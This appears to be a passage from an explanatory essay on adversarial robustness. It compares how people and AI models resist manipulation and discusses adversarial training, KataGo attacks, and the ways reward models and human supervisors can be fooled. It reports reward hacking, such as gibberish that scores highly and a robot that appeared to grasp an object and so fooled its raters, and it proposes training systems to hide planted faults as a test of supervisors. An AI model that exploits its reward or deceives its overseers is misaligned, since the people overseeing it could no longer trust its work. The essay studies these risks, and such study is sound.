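People's circumstances also give them protections that an AI system may lack. Suppose a person and a model each give in to one manipulation attempt in ten million. A person who faced ten attempts a day for fifty years would have less than a 2% chance of ever giving in. A model that faced ten million a day would give in about once a day, and an attacker could then repeat the successful attempt on every other copy. Relatives, colleagues and courts may also step in when a person behaves strangely, whereas a model has only the safeguards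 its developer and users have arranged.

The argument is therefore more convincing for a system that works privately on tasks from trusted people than for one that answers the public. A weaker kind of robustness might also be enough. The FAR.AI researchers would consider the problem solved if nobody could in practice exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe, even if attackers could always trick a system into giving up 10% more in a trade. Greenspan's safety net likewise limited his loss without making him harder to deceive.

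### Whether people prove that machines can be more robust

Elsayed and colleagues point out that brains showed object recognition was possible before any program could do it, and that brains' resistance to attack could show the same about robustness. Stanislav Fort, a co-author of the study by Salvatore's group on the dimensions of concepts, argues this more confidently. He thinks people see in a fundamentally better way, and that no small change to an image could make a person mistake a cat for a rocket, even if the attacker had full knowledge of the brain. He has built image classifiers that borrow ideas from biology and reports that they are very robust for the computing power they use, though any measured robustness is only an upper limit until stronger attacks have been tried.

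People resist perturbations designed for ordinary networks, which shows that those particular errors are avoidable. Fort's claim about an attacker with full knowledge goes beyond the evidence, since nobody has run that attack. The photographs altered by Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo are some evidence against the claim, but the changes were larger than those that fool ordinary networks, so Fort could still be right about very small changes.

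The essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* draws a hopeful conclusion from the same photographs. If pictures designed to fool an adversarially trained network also change what people see, the network must have learned to see somewhat as people do. In a simpler example from the essay, an attacker allowed only limited changes to a handwritten 9 makes such a network misread it by erasing part of the loop, which makes it look like a 4 or a 7 to people too. On this reading, networks can approach human robustness partly because people are less robust than they seem.

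The essay connects this to a 2018 disagreement between two AI risk researchers. Eliezer Yudkowsky expected that networks trained by the usual methods would keep "weird squiggles", odd errors that a powerful intelligence could find, and that more computing power alone would not remove them. Paul Christiano's best guess was that adversarial training would probably work if the network was large enough and had enough data. The essay treats the altered photographs as some evidence for Christiano's view, but not proof.

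Later evidence is mixed. The pictures Reznik and colleagues generated show that even robust networks differ from people on unusual inputs. In Go, adversarial training removed one version of an error but left similar versions. Christiano's view could still be right, because only a few tenths of a percent of KataGo's practice games started from positions with rings, and nine rounds of attack and defence may be too few.

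Go is also an example of how little it helps engineers to know that robustness is possible. Amateurs judge rings of stones correctly and can explain how in a few sentences, so a robust method certainly exists. Yet Tseng and colleagues could not get a far stronger Go program to learn one reliably from many examples. In 2023 the FAR.AI researchers gave a 20% chance that robustness in their sense would arrive before AI transforms the economy, a 45% chance that it would arrive afterwards and a 35% chance that it never would, figures they describe as subjective.

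A different problem, raised in a comment under *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, is that to train a network adversarially, developers must decide what changes an attacker may make and know the right answer for each altered input. They can assume that a slightly altered picture of a cat still shows a cat, but they have no such rule for whether an unfamiliar plan would be good for people. They would have to ask someone, who may also be vulnerable to attack.

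### Supervisors who can be fooled

Developers commonly train AI systems on human approval. People rate a sample of answers, a second network called a reward model learns to predict the ratings, and the developers train the main system to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Training rewards anything that raises the score, including an answer that exploits a mistake in the scoring, so the training process can act like an attacker even if neither the developers nor the system intends to deceive anyone.

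Wei Dai, a cryptographer who writes about AI safety, has argued that researchers overlook the human side of this problem. He suspects that people behave sensibly only within a limited range of situations and may behave badly just outside it, much as networks do. If he is right, an AI that does what its users want could still be unsafe, because it or someone else could change what they want. Extremely persuasive but wrong arguments would be the human equivalent of adversarial images. *Arguments for Robustness in AI Alignment* lists the related worry that attacks transferring from networks to people could produce "super-stimuli", which provoke a stronger response than anything natural. Altered photographs have produced such responses in monkey neurons, but those experiments did not measure behaviour.

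Critics of Dai's comparison note that people can stop and reason when a first impression seems suspicious, which an ordinary image classifier cannot do. Dai accepts that intuition and reasoning can check each other, but notes that both can favor the same wrong conclusion, especially when someone wants it to be true. Greenspan, for example, already liked an investment and reasoned away his friend's warning about it.

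The FAR.AI essay examines "helper" systems, such as reward models, that developers use to train or check a main system. Reward models for language have given high scores to gibberish, so developers limit how far training may change the main system's answers. A person would notice gibberish and could correct the reward model. But systems in training have also fooled human raters, as when a robot appeared to grasp an object without doing so.

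A reward model is a surrogate for the person whose ratings it learned from, so an answer that exploits the reward model is like a transfer attack on that person. If the attack doesn't transfer, the person can see that something is wrong. As a reward model becomes more like its raters, a larger share of its remaining errors will be ones the raters also make. The altered photographs followed this pattern, since alterations based on networks with more humanlike vision were better at changing what people saw. A better reward model could therefore leave fewer mistakes for the system to exploit, but make the remaining ones harder for people to notice.

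The FAR.AI researchers think the risk is highest when developers train the main system directly on the helper's score. They think it is lower when the main system only imitates human examples or when the helper only inspects the finished system. Even with a final inspection, the system gets more than one chance to pass if developers respond to a failure by adjusting the training and trying again. They are likely to do this because a large system is too expensive to discard after one bad result.

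Participants in the persuasion experiments missed an AI's false claims, and Project Alpha fooled scientists, which is good evidence that people can approve of things they should reject. Neither shows how often experienced supervisors of AI make such mistakes, especially when they have good tools and suspect deception. Researchers could measure this by having supervisors review work that contains planted faults, and by training systems to hide those faults from them.

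When supervisors can check a result directly, they can rely less on their impressions. A scale can show whether the robot has lifted the object, a proof checker can verify a proof, and strict controls tested the claimed psychic powers in Project Alpha. Advice about a new law or a long-term investment is harder to check, because the result may not be known for years and people may disagree about whether it was good.
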